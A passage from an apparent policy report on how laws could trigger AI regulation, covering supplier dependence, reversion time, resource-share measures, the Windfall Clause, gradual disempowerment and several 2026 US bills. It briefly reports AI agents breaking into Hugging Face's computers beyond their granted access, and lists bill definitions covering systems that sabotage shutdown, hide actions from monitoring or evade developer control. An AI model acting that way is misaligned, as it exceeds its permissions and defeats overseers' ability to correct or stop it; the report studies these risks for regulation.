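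Suppose two suppliers each serve 30 banks. If one fails, its customers can switch to a rival in a day, so the total disruption is 30 bank-days. If the other fails, its customers need six months to switch, so the total is about 5,500 bank-days. Even the first supplier may be irreplaceable if all 30 banks need to switch on the same day and no rival has room for them. A regulator should therefore assess how long a supplier's customers would need if they all had to switch at once.

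For the electricity dispatcher, reversion time measures how long it would take to replace it with human engineers. When one AI model replaces another, the technical switch may take less time than testing the new model. A bank might connect its software to another company's model in an afternoon, then spend months checking that the new model makes acceptable loan decisions.

The UK has a similar scheme for suppliers that its regulators call "critical third parties". Mondaq's *HM Treasury Makes First Designations Under UK CTP Regime* (2026) explains that the Treasury chooses them, generally on the recommendation of the financial regulators. The scheme came into force in January 2025, and the first designations took effect 18 months later.

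| Rule | Whom it covers | What decides | Designated so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Dodd-Frank Act | Banks | Assets of at least $250 billion | Every bank above the threshold |
| EU DORA | Technology suppliers to financial firms | Systemic effect, reliance and replaceability | 19 suppliers in November 2025 |
| UK critical third parties | Suppliers to financial firms | Possible effect of a failure on stability or confidence | 9 suppliers by November 2026 |

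The EU's list includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, as well as data-centre operators and telecommunications companies, according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*. The UK's list began with companies from the Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle groups. The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs* reports that the UK added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 in November 2026.

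These designations only partly meet the Treasury Committee's request to designate the major AI and cloud providers, because none of the nine is a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Designation also applies to a particular legal entity, so designating Google's cloud company doesn't automatically cover another Google company that develops models.

The government's press release, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026), adds that oversight covers only the systemic services a supplier provides to the financial sector. Regulators can gather information about those services, assess their resilience and enforce rules on recovering from disruption. These powers are well suited to a cloud outage, but less clearly suited to a model that stays online while giving 50 banks the same bad advice.

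### Control that permissions don't show

One objection to a control trigger is that it can miss a supplier that has more influence than any of its customers. Suppose five companies each dispatch 12 per cent of a country's electricity with software from the same supplier. None reaches a 20 per cent threshold, but one bad update from the supplier could disrupt 60 per cent of the country's electricity.

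Finance has had a failure of this type. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* says that a cloud outage in October 2025 affected many financial firms. BlackRock's Aladdin platform, which supplies investment technology to other institutions, raises a similar concern because those institutions all depend on it, even though each may keep authority over its own money.

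The remedy is to add up dependence by supplier as well as by operator. The designation schemes use this reasoning. In *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) explains that one failure could affect many firms or markets at once. An electricity regulator could add up dependence on dispatch software in the same way if it knew who supplied each company.

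Operators may not know which AI models they rely on. A utility might buy demand forecasts from one company, which uses a second company's model running in a third company's cloud. The utility's contract might name only the first company. According to the analysis of SB 1011, it is unclear whether California's utilities regulator has information from every utility about the types of AI model in use.

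Outside suppliers of AI are already common in finance. A survey by the Bank of England and the FCA found that third parties supplied 53 per cent of high-materiality AI systems at UK financial firms (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). Their previous survey found that third parties supplied a third of all AI uses (Bank of England, 2024, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*). The first figure covers only high-materiality systems and the second covers all uses, so together they do not show that the share rose. Linklaters' *AI in financial services survey results shine light on third party risks* notes that reliance on outside providers affects how well firms understand the AI they use.

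A law could require suppliers to name their own suppliers and to give notice before they replace a model. It could also treat any component that an operator can't identify as if it had full control, so that the operator would no longer benefit from not asking and would have a strong reason to find out. Some dependencies would still go unnoticed, for example when a supplier several steps away changed its model without telling anyone.

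General agents raise a harder problem because they can gain access that nobody gave them. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an accurate list of their permissions would not have included Hugging Face's computers, so a trigger based on the authority agents are given would have missed the danger.

Lawmakers could try to solve this by defining control to include anything a system can break into. The trigger would then cover every model good enough at hacking, so a regulator would have to test capabilities to apply it. A control trigger therefore can't replace capability tests for general agents. The dispatcher has no hacking skills, so its permissions are a much better guide to what it can do. Operators can reduce the risk of AI break-ins by isolating control rooms from the internet and limiting what any one account can do, which also protects them against human intruders.

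### Tracking dependence

To apply a control trigger, a regulator would first need an inventory of the AI components in each facility. The entry for the electricity dispatcher would list the software's supplier, the stations it can control, any limits on its orders and the people who can override it. It would also give the share of supply it controls and the latest measured reversion time. The operator would have to update the entry whenever it changed the software's permissions. Since the inventory would help an attacker choose targets, the regulator should keep the details secret and publish only totals.

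Finance has the most developed supplier registers. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), EU financial firms must keep records of their technology service contracts, and the authorities used these records to choose the 19 critical suppliers. British firms must report more detail about the third parties they rely on from 2027, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* (2026). A contract can identify a supplier without showing which AI model it uses or what the model is allowed to do, so an AI register would also need to record those details.

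The Bank of England and the FCA survey firms about AI every two years. In the 2024 survey, 75 per cent of firms were already using AI, up from 58 per cent in 2022. An overall percentage shows how common AI is, but not how far firms depend on the same suppliers. If 53 of 100 important systems use AI from outside, one supplier might provide 50 of them, or 53 suppliers might provide one each. The first case is far more dangerous because one supplier's failure could disrupt 50 systems at once.

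Breeden says that a group of public and private organisations set up by the Bank and the FCA is studying concentration among model providers. Its work could help fill the data gaps that the Financial Stability Board has warned about. Electricity and water regulators could start with a simpler requirement to disclose AI components. A California Senate committee estimated that the revised SB 1011 would cost the utilities regulator in the high hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, including reviewing safety plans and enforcing the rules.

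Incident reports would show where the inventory was wrong. California's utilities must already report certain serious accidents to their regulator within two to four hours. SB 1011 as introduced would have also required reports on failures that a high-risk automated system contributed to, followed by an explanation of the root cause within 30 days. Regulators should also collect reports of near misses, such as a bad order that an engineer stopped just in time, which a threshold of 500 affected customers would exclude.

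Drills are the best way to measure reversion time, since without them an operator can only estimate it. One drill a year is weak evidence, because a team that fails one drill in five would still have an 80 per cent chance of passing, but only about a 7 per cent chance of passing 12 monthly drills in a row. Some drills should take place when demand is high, since taking over is harder on a winter evening than on a spring morning. Because a drill might itself cause a blackout, engineers could practise in a simulator first, then take over 500 MW of the dispatcher's 5,000 MW before attempting the rest.

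## Share of economic resources as a trigger

A resource share is the fraction of a resource, such as money, energy or trading volume, that AI systems allocate. The hypothetical electricity dispatcher, for example, allocates half of its region's power. Lawmakers could impose duties once AI systems' share passed a threshold, such as 20 per cent of a country's freight spending.

A control trigger is designed for sudden failures such as blackouts. A trigger based on resource share could also address the worry that people will gradually hand so many economic decisions to AI that they can't easily take them back. But the share of resources AI allocates is harder to measure than training compute, and people often confuse it with other quantities.

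### Consumption, ownership and allocation

"AI's share of the economy" could mean the resources that AI systems consume, that AI companies earn or own, or that AI systems allocate without a human decision. These three amounts can differ greatly for the same system. The first three examples in the table are invented, and the fourth is the program involved in the 2010 flash crash.

| Example | AI consumes | An AI company earns | AI allocates |
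|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre training an unreleased chatbot | 100 MW | Nothing yet | Nothing |
| Chatbot that answers a firm's staff | A few kilowatts | $1 million a year | Nothing |
| Electricity dispatcher | 1 kilowatt | A software fee | 5,000 MW |
| Selling program, 2010 | Almost nothing | Nothing | The pace of $4.1 billion in sales |

The dispatcher directs five million times as much power as it consumes. A rule based on data-centre electricity use would cover the training site but miss the dispatcher. A rule based on company revenue could have the same problem, because a customer might pay $1,000 for an agent that places $1 million of orders and $1 million for a chatbot that places none. The selling program was ordinary software, but it shows that a program can direct billions of dollars without belonging to an AI company.

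Allocation can be measured in several ways. At one point in the flash crash, high-frequency traders were mostly passing contracts back and forth to one another, so their net effect on ownership was about 135 times smaller than their trading volume. The result also depends on the market and the period. Knight Capital's faulty router briefly dominated trading in a few dozen stocks, but the same orders would be a tiny share of a year's trading in all US shares. A law would therefore have to specify the resource, the market, the period and whether to count gross or net amounts.

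### A promise that depends on profit

The best-known proposal to attach duties to an economic share measures ownership of resources rather than control over their allocation. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies promise in advance to donate part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough in AI could produce them. What a company owes depends on its profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profit within its bracket.

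World output will exceed $128 trillion in 2026, according to Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), which uses International Monetary Fund forecasts. At that level, the brackets are as follows.

| Profit as a share of world output | Profit in 2026 | Rate on profit in this bracket |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $128 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $128 billion to $1.28 trillion | 1% |
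| 1% to 10% | $1.28 trillion to $12.8 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12.8 trillion | 50% |

A company with a profit of $2 trillion would owe nothing on the first $128 billion, $11.5 billion on the next $1.152 trillion and $144 billion on the remaining $720 billion. The total is about $155.5 billion, or just under 8 per cent of its profit.

No AI developer seems close to that. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. A year at that rate would bring in about $68 billion, or 0.05 per cent of world output. Anthropic would owe nothing even if all of that were profit, and it made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. But its revenue had grown by 47 per cent since the previous quarter. Two more quarters of such growth would take annualised revenue past $128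 billion, while profit might still be zero.

Profit also depends on how it is measured. *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes The Register's summary of Anthropic's results for the first half of 2026. The company reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, of which $72.4 billion was an accounting adjustment linked to its rising valuation. It had an operating loss of $693 million, or an operating profit of $1.6 billion by its own adjusted method. If a clause didn't specify the method, a company could argue for the lowest result. World output is less contentious, but the clause would still have to name a year. Payments would begin at about $118 billion in profit if the clause used the World Bank's 2025 figure of $118.35 trillion (FRED, *Gross Domestic Product for World*, 2026).

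The gradual scale is the part of the design most useful for other triggers. A company that passes $128 billion by one dollar owes one cent, so it has little reason to stay just below that amount. The revenue thresholds in the state frontier laws, by contrast, impose a whole set of duties at once. O'Keefe and colleagues also want companies to owe small sums before they reach true windfall profits, partly to test whether the arrangement works.

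O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxing the profits might be better overall, but point out that a windfall clause needs the agreement of only a few companies rather than a political majority, and could send money to countries that can't tax the company. *Democratising AI* (2023) describes the clause as a middle way for similar reasons. Its weakness is that a company has to volunteer. The clause is also better at sharing wealth than at preventing harm, since a company can pay after its accounts close but can't go back and supervise decisions it has already left to machines.

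### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case for watching how economic resources are allocated. They argue that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and government even if no AI system tried to seize power and each one did what its owner asked.

They argue that these institutions serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because the institutions need human workers. Labour has received around 60 per cent of US output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Most people have money to spend because firms need their work, and firms make what people want in order to earn that money.

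If AI did most work more cheaply, wages would shrink, and firms would have less reason to produce for people who live on wages. A government that taxed AI profits instead of wages would depend less on educated and cooperative citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to "rentier" states, which live off income such as oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to the public. The process would involve thousands of ordinary systems with ordinary owners rather than a single industrial planner. Competition would keep it going, because a company that insisted on human approval for every decision would lose business to a faster rival.

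People might not notice that they are losing influence, because they could be growing richer at the same time. Suppose people direct $90 billion of an economy's spending and AI systems direct $10 billion. Decades later, people direct $120 billion and AI systems $280 billion. People control a third more money, but their share has fallen from 90 to 30 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues call this "relative" disempowerment. In "absolute" disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and materials until many people can't afford necessities, even though total output looks healthy.

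They therefore propose indicators that ordinary growth figures leave out:

- AI's share of GDP, as a category separate from labour and capital
- the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make
- the amount that AI systems spend without supervision
- the distribution of wealth between industries that rely on AI and those that rely on people

For culture and politics, they would track how much widely consumed content people still create, how complex legislation has become and what part AI plays in legal processes.

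Unsupervised spending is the closest of these to resource share. AI's share of GDP would be much harder to calculate. If a lawyer uses an AI tool to do a $1,000 job in half the time, somebody must decide how much of the $1,000 to credit to the tool. Kulveit and colleagues give regulators indicators to monitor, but they set no thresholds that could serve as triggers, and they list where the tipping points lie as a subject for research.

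### Would people let it happen?

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they all assume that AI progress continues uninterrupted while humans are gradually disempowered. This assumption is open to doubt, since people losing their income would have strong reason to interrupt that progress and could do so while they still had votes.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that each institution people might use to resist is under pressure too. Companies that profit from AI can lobby governments and influence public opinion, and a country that limits AI may fall behind one that doesn't. So the disagreement is partly about how strong competition is. Within one country, regulators can remove much of the competitive pressure by binding every firm at once, as they did when they made all exchanges pause trading in a falling share. Usually nobody has that authority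 over countries, so the reply is more convincing when applied to competition between them.

A second doubt is that when earlier machines took over weaving and arithmetic, people moved to other work. Kulveit and colleagues answer that those machines automated particular tasks, while AI may come to compete with people in nearly all cognitive work. The argument therefore depends again on breadth. No single system has to be general, but together the systems must cover most of the work people could move to.

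People might also keep their influence by owning the machines, or by voting for a government that shares out the proceeds. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that either would last. They cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution with most of the advantages and still lost power to entrepreneurs. They also warn that people living on state payments depend on a state that no longer depends on them. The analogy with oil states makes this plausible but doesn't prove it, since Norway stayed democratic after becoming a major oil producer. A country's existing institutions evidently matter as well as the source of its income.

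The main objection to using this share as a trigger is that people can delegate a decision without losing control of it. Someone who lets a program manage her savings can close the account tomorrow. A resource share of 60 per cent might mean that people have lost control of a market, or only that they have stopped doing tedious work. Kulveit and colleagues themselves list the difference between helpful assistance and harmful displacement as an open question. A regulator could start by combining the share with reversion time, the measure used for the dispatcher. A high share would be much less worrying if buyers could take back their decisions within a day than if nobody remembered how to make them.

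### Acting on size before harm

Imposing duties because of a share of economic resources alone, without evidence of harm, has a rough precedent in the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022). The act aims to keep digital markets open and fair, and it applies to "gatekeepers", large platforms that other businesses need to reach their customers.

Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, a gatekeeper must have a significant impact on the EU market, provide an important gateway between businesses and users, and hold an "entrenched and durable position" or be likely to hold one soon. Proving these conditions one by one would be slow. According to Better Regulation's *Article 3 Designation of gatekeepers*, the law therefore presumes that a company meets them if it passes certain numerical thresholds. The Council of the EU's *Digital Markets Act* lists these as either €7.5 billion in annual EU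 turnover over three years or a market value of €75 billion, plus 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU.

Lawmakers based the DMA's financial thresholds on company size, not on a measurement of harm. Agence Europe's *DMA designation thresholds and interoperability at heart of provisional agreement* quotes Commissioner Thierry Breton as explaining that the thresholds roughly matched the top half of an index of 50 leading companies.

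An AI rule could reduce false positives by borrowing this test's requirements that several conditions be met at once and that a position last. A burst of trading like Knight's would not meet a three-year test, so a control trigger should cover it instead. The rule could also borrow the presumption. A law might presume that a supplier is economically important once its systems have allocated 10 per cent of spending in a named market for a year. The supplier could rebut this by showing that its customers could quickly go back to deciding for themselves.

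The comparison is limited because a company's accounts show its turnover but not the resources that AI allocates. Economists also have a well-developed explanation of how a dominant platform can exploit the businesses that depend on it, whereas the link between AI's resource share and a loss of human influence is still a hypothesis. This uncertainty is a reason to begin with disclosure and planning duties rather than limits on how much AI may allocate.

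### Whose decision was it?

To calculate a share, an official has to know which decisions to count. In the flash crash, the mutual-fund company decided what to sell, and its program set the pace, which made the sale dangerous. Crediting the program with either all or none of the $4.1 billion would ignore one of those decisions. A payroll program is easier to classify, because it only pays wages that a manager has set. If it also chose who got overtime, it would be allocating money.

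Suppose a retailer spends $100 million on stock. Its AI software orders $60 million of goods by itself and recommends another $30 million, which a buyer approves. The buyer chooses the last $10 million alone. AI's share is 60 per cent if approved recommendations don't count and 90 per cent if they do. If the buyer has never rejected a recommendation, 90 per cent is more accurate.

It is also unclear which system to credit. One agent may have forecast demand, another compared prices and a third placed the $60 million of orders. Crediting each with the full amount would give a total of $180 million, more than the retailer's total spending. The regulator could avoid this by counting each order once, against the company whose account paid for it, and recording the contributing systems separately. The retailer would then carry the duties, and the regulator could still see from the records if one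 model had contributed to half the country's orders.

This method can be used to identify who paid, but not who is to blame for a general loss of influence, and perhaps nobody is. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a process with many agents and no single defining event. It concludes that much of the work to manage the risk would be downstream, in how society integrates AI and ensures that people's needs are met. If so, tax and employment policy may reduce the risk more than duties on any particular system.

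### Many small systems, and companies that divide

Suppose 2,000 businesses each let an AI system allocate 0.03 per cent of a country's freight spending. Together the systems allocate 60 per cent, but a trigger set at 1 per cent per business would cover none of them.

Lawmakers could instead apply the trigger to AI's total share of spending across a market. Once official figures showed that AI allocated more than half of freight spending, every business above a modest size would have to keep staff who could place orders by hand. Market-wide circuit breakers likewise bind every trader because of movements in the whole market. A business couldn't tell from its own books when its duties would begin, so the regulator would have to publish the total and give notice. Some owners would reasonably complain that they had changed nothing and that their competitors' choices had brought them under the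 law, which is another reason to keep the duties light.

Counting the total also prevents the simplest form of evasion, which is splitting up a company. Under the Windfall Clause, the company with a $2 trillion profit could divide itself into 20 companies with profits of $100 billion each. Each would fall below the $128 billion threshold, so the $155.5 billion obligation would disappear. By contrast, dividing a freight company would not change AI's share of all freight spending.

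When rules apply company by company, lawmakers can add up the figures of affiliates, as the state frontier laws do with revenue. This works less well when the companies have different owners and cooperate only by contract. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about contractual loopholes and strategic accounting, and think careful drafting could remove only part of the problem.

Profit can also move to other companies when no one is trying to evade the clause. Financial Express reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with partners that include Amazon and Google. If developers pay most of their income to the companies that supply their computers, a windfall from AI could end up with a supplier that never signed the clause.

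### Measuring what AI allocates

Official surveys are the obvious place to start measuring the share of economic resources that AI allocates, but their current questions are about adoption. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that 22 per cent of US firms used AI, up from 18 per cent eight months earlier on the same Census Bureau question. A firm that drafts one email with a chatbot counts the same as a firm whose agents place all its orders. AI would allocate nothing if the 22 per cent all used it only to draft emails, but it might allocate most of the economy's purchases if they all had agents place their orders and were the largest firms, with 80 per cent of business spending. A better question would be how much money a firm's software committed last month without a person's approval, although many firms would at first have to guess.

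Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. This more detailed figure comes closer to measuring who makes decisions, but humans still supervised the work, Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and the estimate covers research at a single, unusual company. It also does not show what share of the company's research chips went to the projects Claude led. Claude would have had a large part in allocating the chips if that share was 60 per cent, but not if it was 5 per cent.

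Even within that company, how large AI's role appears depends on the measure. Anthropic also said that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to its code in September. People could cite that figure to argue that AI had taken over, or cite the 74 per cent of research that Claude did not lead to argue that people were in charge. Neither figure measures how much money Claude can spend.

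Tagging transactions would measure allocation more directly. Whenever an AI agent paid a bill or placed an order, the payment record would identify the agent, its legal owner and the model behind it, and state whether a person had approved the transaction. The registered identities that Tomašev and colleagues propose for agents would supply some of this information. Banks could then report totals by industry and by model without disclosing individual payments.

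Some agents would pay through ordinary accounts without a tag, so officials would need to audit a sample of untagged payments. Suppose 10 per cent of all payments carry a tag, and an audit of 1,000 untagged payments finds that agents made 50 of them. Agents then made about 5 per cent of the remaining 90 per cent, which adds 4.5 points and brings their share of all payments to roughly 14.5 per cent, give or take about a point. The audit would depend on companies' internal records, which a company could falsify to hide its agents.

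Electricity meters reliably measure how much power data centres consume, which helps in planning power stations, but they don't show who or what decides where electricity goes. To find that out, an energy regulator would need grid operators' dispatch records, showing which orders came from software and which from engineers. Exchanges are better prepared because they already record every order precisely enough for officials to reconstruct the flash crash. They could require firms to mark each order that a program chose without a person's approval. Officials could then calculate AI's gross and net share of trading in every stock at the end of each day.

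## Laws and proposals that combine capability and impact

A compute threshold misses the hypothetical electricity dispatcher, and a threshold based on control or users misses a powerful chatbot that nobody uses yet. A law could cover both systems by including both thresholds, but only if meeting either one is enough to trigger regulation.

### Either, both, or one after the other

A law can apply when a system meets either a capability condition or an impact condition, or only when it meets both. Lawmakers can also use one condition to decide when to open an inquiry and the other to decide its outcome. In the table, a system meets the capability condition if it is a general-purpose model above a compute threshold. It meets the impact condition if it reaches many people or controls an important service.

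| System | Capability | Impact | Either suffices | Both required | Capability opens an inquiry, impact decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular chatbot | Yes | Yes | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Unused chatbot | Yes | No | Covered | Not covered | Inquiry only |
| Electricity dispatcher | No | Yes | Covered | Not covered | No inquiry |
| Small firm's spam filter | No | No | Not covered | Not covered | No inquiry |

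A law that requires both capability and impact doesn't cover the dispatcher, because a system that lacks generality fails the test however large its impact. It also excludes the unused chatbot, which a capability trigger alone would cover. Adding impact as a second requirement therefore makes a frontier AI law cover fewer systems without closing its gap for narrow ones.

If capability triggers the inquiry, the full duties apply to the same systems as under a rule requiring both capability and impact, but the regulator also learns something about the unused chatbot. If impact triggered it instead, officials would examine the dispatcher and then have to exempt it from those duties because it isn't general.

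A law that applies when either the capability or the impact condition is met can cover dangerous systems that meet only one, but it covers far more systems than a law that requires both. Suppose 30 models in a country meet the capability condition, 400 systems meet the impact condition and 10 meet both. Requiring both would cover 10 systems, while accepting either would cover 420.

The same trade-off applies to errors, because requiring both tests produces fewer false alarms but misses more dangerous systems than accepting either. Suppose each test catches 80 per cent of dangerous systems and wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless ones, and the two tests err independently. Requiring both catches 64 per cent of the dangerous systems, while accepting either catches 96 per cent. Among 10,000 harmless systems, requiring both flags 25 and accepting either flags 975. The 64 per cent figure is too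 high for narrow systems, because a generality test misses all of them, so requiring both tests catches none.

A law that applies on the basis of either capability or impact can impose different duties on those it covers. It could require secure storage and tests for dangerous skills for the unused chatbot, and require the dispatcher's operator to hold drills.

### Reach in the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model enters the heavier category if it exceeds the 10^25 presumption or the Commission designates it. Annex XIII lists the criteria for designation, which include reach, and presumes that a model's reach is high once it has 10,000 registered business users. The rule has this form:

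general-purpose AND (above 10^25 FLOP OR designated by the Commission)

The "or" lets the Commission add a popular model that took little compute to train, but the first condition must be met in every case. Suppose a company sells one card-fraud filter to 12,000 shops in the EU. That is more than enough business users, but the annex doesn't apply because the filter is narrow. If the company switched to a small general-purpose model to do the same job for the same shops, the Commission could consider designating it, even though the shops' customers might face the same risk of having a payment wrongly refused.

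The EU AI Act as a whole comes closer to applying when either condition is met, because its separate high-risk category covers listed uses of narrow systems. The category's weakness is that a narrow system whose use isn't listed stays outside both sets of duties, however many people it affects.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that combines compute, revenue and harm. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would impose duties on any company that operates an AI system whose development took more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices, offers the system to outsiders, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

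Size would determine which companies must maintain the ability to cut off users, stop the system from answering or shut it down. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to take any of these steps after a "covered incident". Covered incidents include conduct that the developer or operator didn't intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage. They also include some conduct that causes no damage, such as a system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from monitoring or pursuing a goal nobody gave it.

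The bill has no generality clause, so a narrow system could qualify, though few would in practice. Knight Capital's router caused losses of more than four times the bill's damage figure in 2012, but it took no training compute, so the bill would not have covered it. An algorithm that ranks posts for a billion people is more likely to qualify, since a large platform might spend $100 million on computing to develop one and could attribute much of its advertising revenue to it. Officials would still struggle to show that a covered incident had occurred, because an algorithm that maximises clicks is doing what its operator intended and its effects on health are hard to prove.

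A threshold in dollars, unlike one in FLOP, corresponds to more computing as computing gets cheaper. If an hour on an Nvidia H100 costs $2 and the chip runs at 40 per cent of its rated speed, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 operations. At $1 an hour, it buys about 1.4 × 10^26. This keeps down the number of covered systems but lets dangerous capabilities fall below the threshold. The bill also doesn't specify the date at which computing is priced. A system that took $150 million of computing at $2 an hour would take only $90 million at $1.20, so it might no longer be covered even though it hadn't changed.

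The department would have to revise the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days and then every year. It would have to weigh factors including the burden on small businesses and the need to cover work that could advance biological or cyber capabilities. A secretary worried about biological design tools could try to use these revisions to cover them, although a developer might argue in court that Congress meant the law only for systems costing at least $100 million.

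The bill addresses dependence on AI more than most frontier laws do. The department would have to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, and whether to require companies to be able to move dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version. But an AI company can't ensure a safe return to manual operation on its own, because that depends on whether its customers still have staff who can do the work.

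### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a broader bill on the same day, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It copies the three-part generality clause and the threshold of 10^26 operations from the state frontier laws. It also adds duties that depend on the developer's finances (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

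| Tier | Revenue over three years | AI development spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Reports on new models and serious incidents |
| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published risk framework, registration and a yearly audit |
| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside body |

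The two upper tiers require both revenue and spending, so a new company that had spent $3 billion but sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier. It would move up at a much lower revenue than under the state laws.

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict any frontier model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", even one that its developer used only internally. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after a new finding. The developer could ask for a hearing within ten days of a provisional order and later go to court, but the order would normally stay in force in the meantime.

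This bill can't cover a narrow system independently of a general model. But an emergency order naming a general model would also cover later models trained in substantial part on that model's outputs, unless the secretary decides otherwise. For example, an order restricting a chatbot could also cover a small model that only designs viruses if a laboratory trained it on the chatbot's answers, but not if the laboratory trained it on public biological data.

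Officials also could only raise the bill's thresholds, not lower them to catch cheaper models. That protects small developers from a regulator that wants to expand, but it relies on dangerous models continuing to need at least as much compute and money as they do now. By contrast, Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the earlier Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act defines the systems it covers by 10^26 operations alone, so a narrow system of that size would qualify, and that officials could propose a new definition for Congress to approve.

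### Anthropic's draft

CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays a Politico report of 16 October 2026, describes a bill that the AI company Anthropic has been circulating. The bill would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge, and no other agency could suspend the model.

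AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act. The FRONTIER Act lets an official stop a model and defend the decision afterwards, while Anthropic's draft requires a judge's approval first. Anthropic has an interest in how such orders are made, since the government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026.

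Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the draft bill as an early, private version of ideas that Anthropic had already published. The published framework (Anthropic, 2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and have either more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a yearly AI research budget of more than $1 billion. Because either sum meets the financial requirement, a new company with $3 billion to spend and no sales would probably be covered.

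Anthropic's framework would also cover some narrow systems because of who develops them. A covered developer would have to publish a risk report every six months on all the models it offers to outside users. If such a company released a small biological design tool, the report would have to address how the tool contributes to the risk of biological weapons. A university spin-off releasing an identical tool would have no such duty.

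| Narrow system | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight's order router | No | No | No |
| Electricity dispatcher | No, too little compute | No, not general | No, too little compute |
| Algorithm ranking a billion people's posts | Possibly, if development took over $100 million of computing | No, not general | Only for the risks the framework lists, which don't include harm to public debate |
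| Small biological design tool | Only if officials widen the definition | Only if derived from a model under an order | Yes, if its maker also trains very large models and meets a money test |

### Harm that has happened and harm that might

The Kill Switch Act's damage test concerns harm that has already occurred, while the other two bills concern harm that officials can foresee. Past harm is easier to prove because investigators can count deaths and losses, but it is a poor basis for deciding who should prepare. If Congress dropped the bill's compute and revenue conditions and relied on the damage figure alone, the law would have covered Knight's router only after the 45 minutes in which a shutdown switch would have been useful. Companies would also have 15 days to report an incident, which is soon enough to prevent a second accident or stop a slow one, but far too late for a power grid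 with 90 minutes of spare capacity.

A test based on foreseeable harm can apply before any damage occurs, but someone has to decide how likely the harm must be. The FRONTIER Act refers to a "foreseeable and material risk" and gives no probability. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of helping to cause 10,000 deaths this year. The expected toll is 100, twice the bill's figure of 50, yet the most likely toll by far is zero. Officials could reasonably disagree about whether that risk is material or remote. The bill's general standard, that a model's expected benefits should outweigh its catastrophic risks, doesn't settle the matter because people disagree about the benefits too.

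Even when a narrow system meets a law's definition of a model, the definition of harm can exclude its typical failures. The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act requires the deaths or damage to arise from a single incident. A system that made 100,000 people ill one at a time would never meet that condition. The bill also doesn't count falls in share prices as property damage, so a repeat of the 2010 flash crash would add little toward the $1 billion threshold, however much investors lost. The Kill Switch Act refers more broadly to "economic damages" and doesn't expressly require a single incident, which would make it the better template for covering harm that builds up.

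Laws and proposals also differ in their exceptions for testing. The Kill Switch Act excludes incidents during structured testing, so Anadolu points out that the Hugging Face attack, which helped to prompt the bill, might not have counted. The exception is sensible for a test that stays inside the laboratory, but the bill could end it once a system affects a computer that isn't part of the test.

### Where the bills stood in December 2026

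None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) reports that the Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted it passed before the new Congress met in January.

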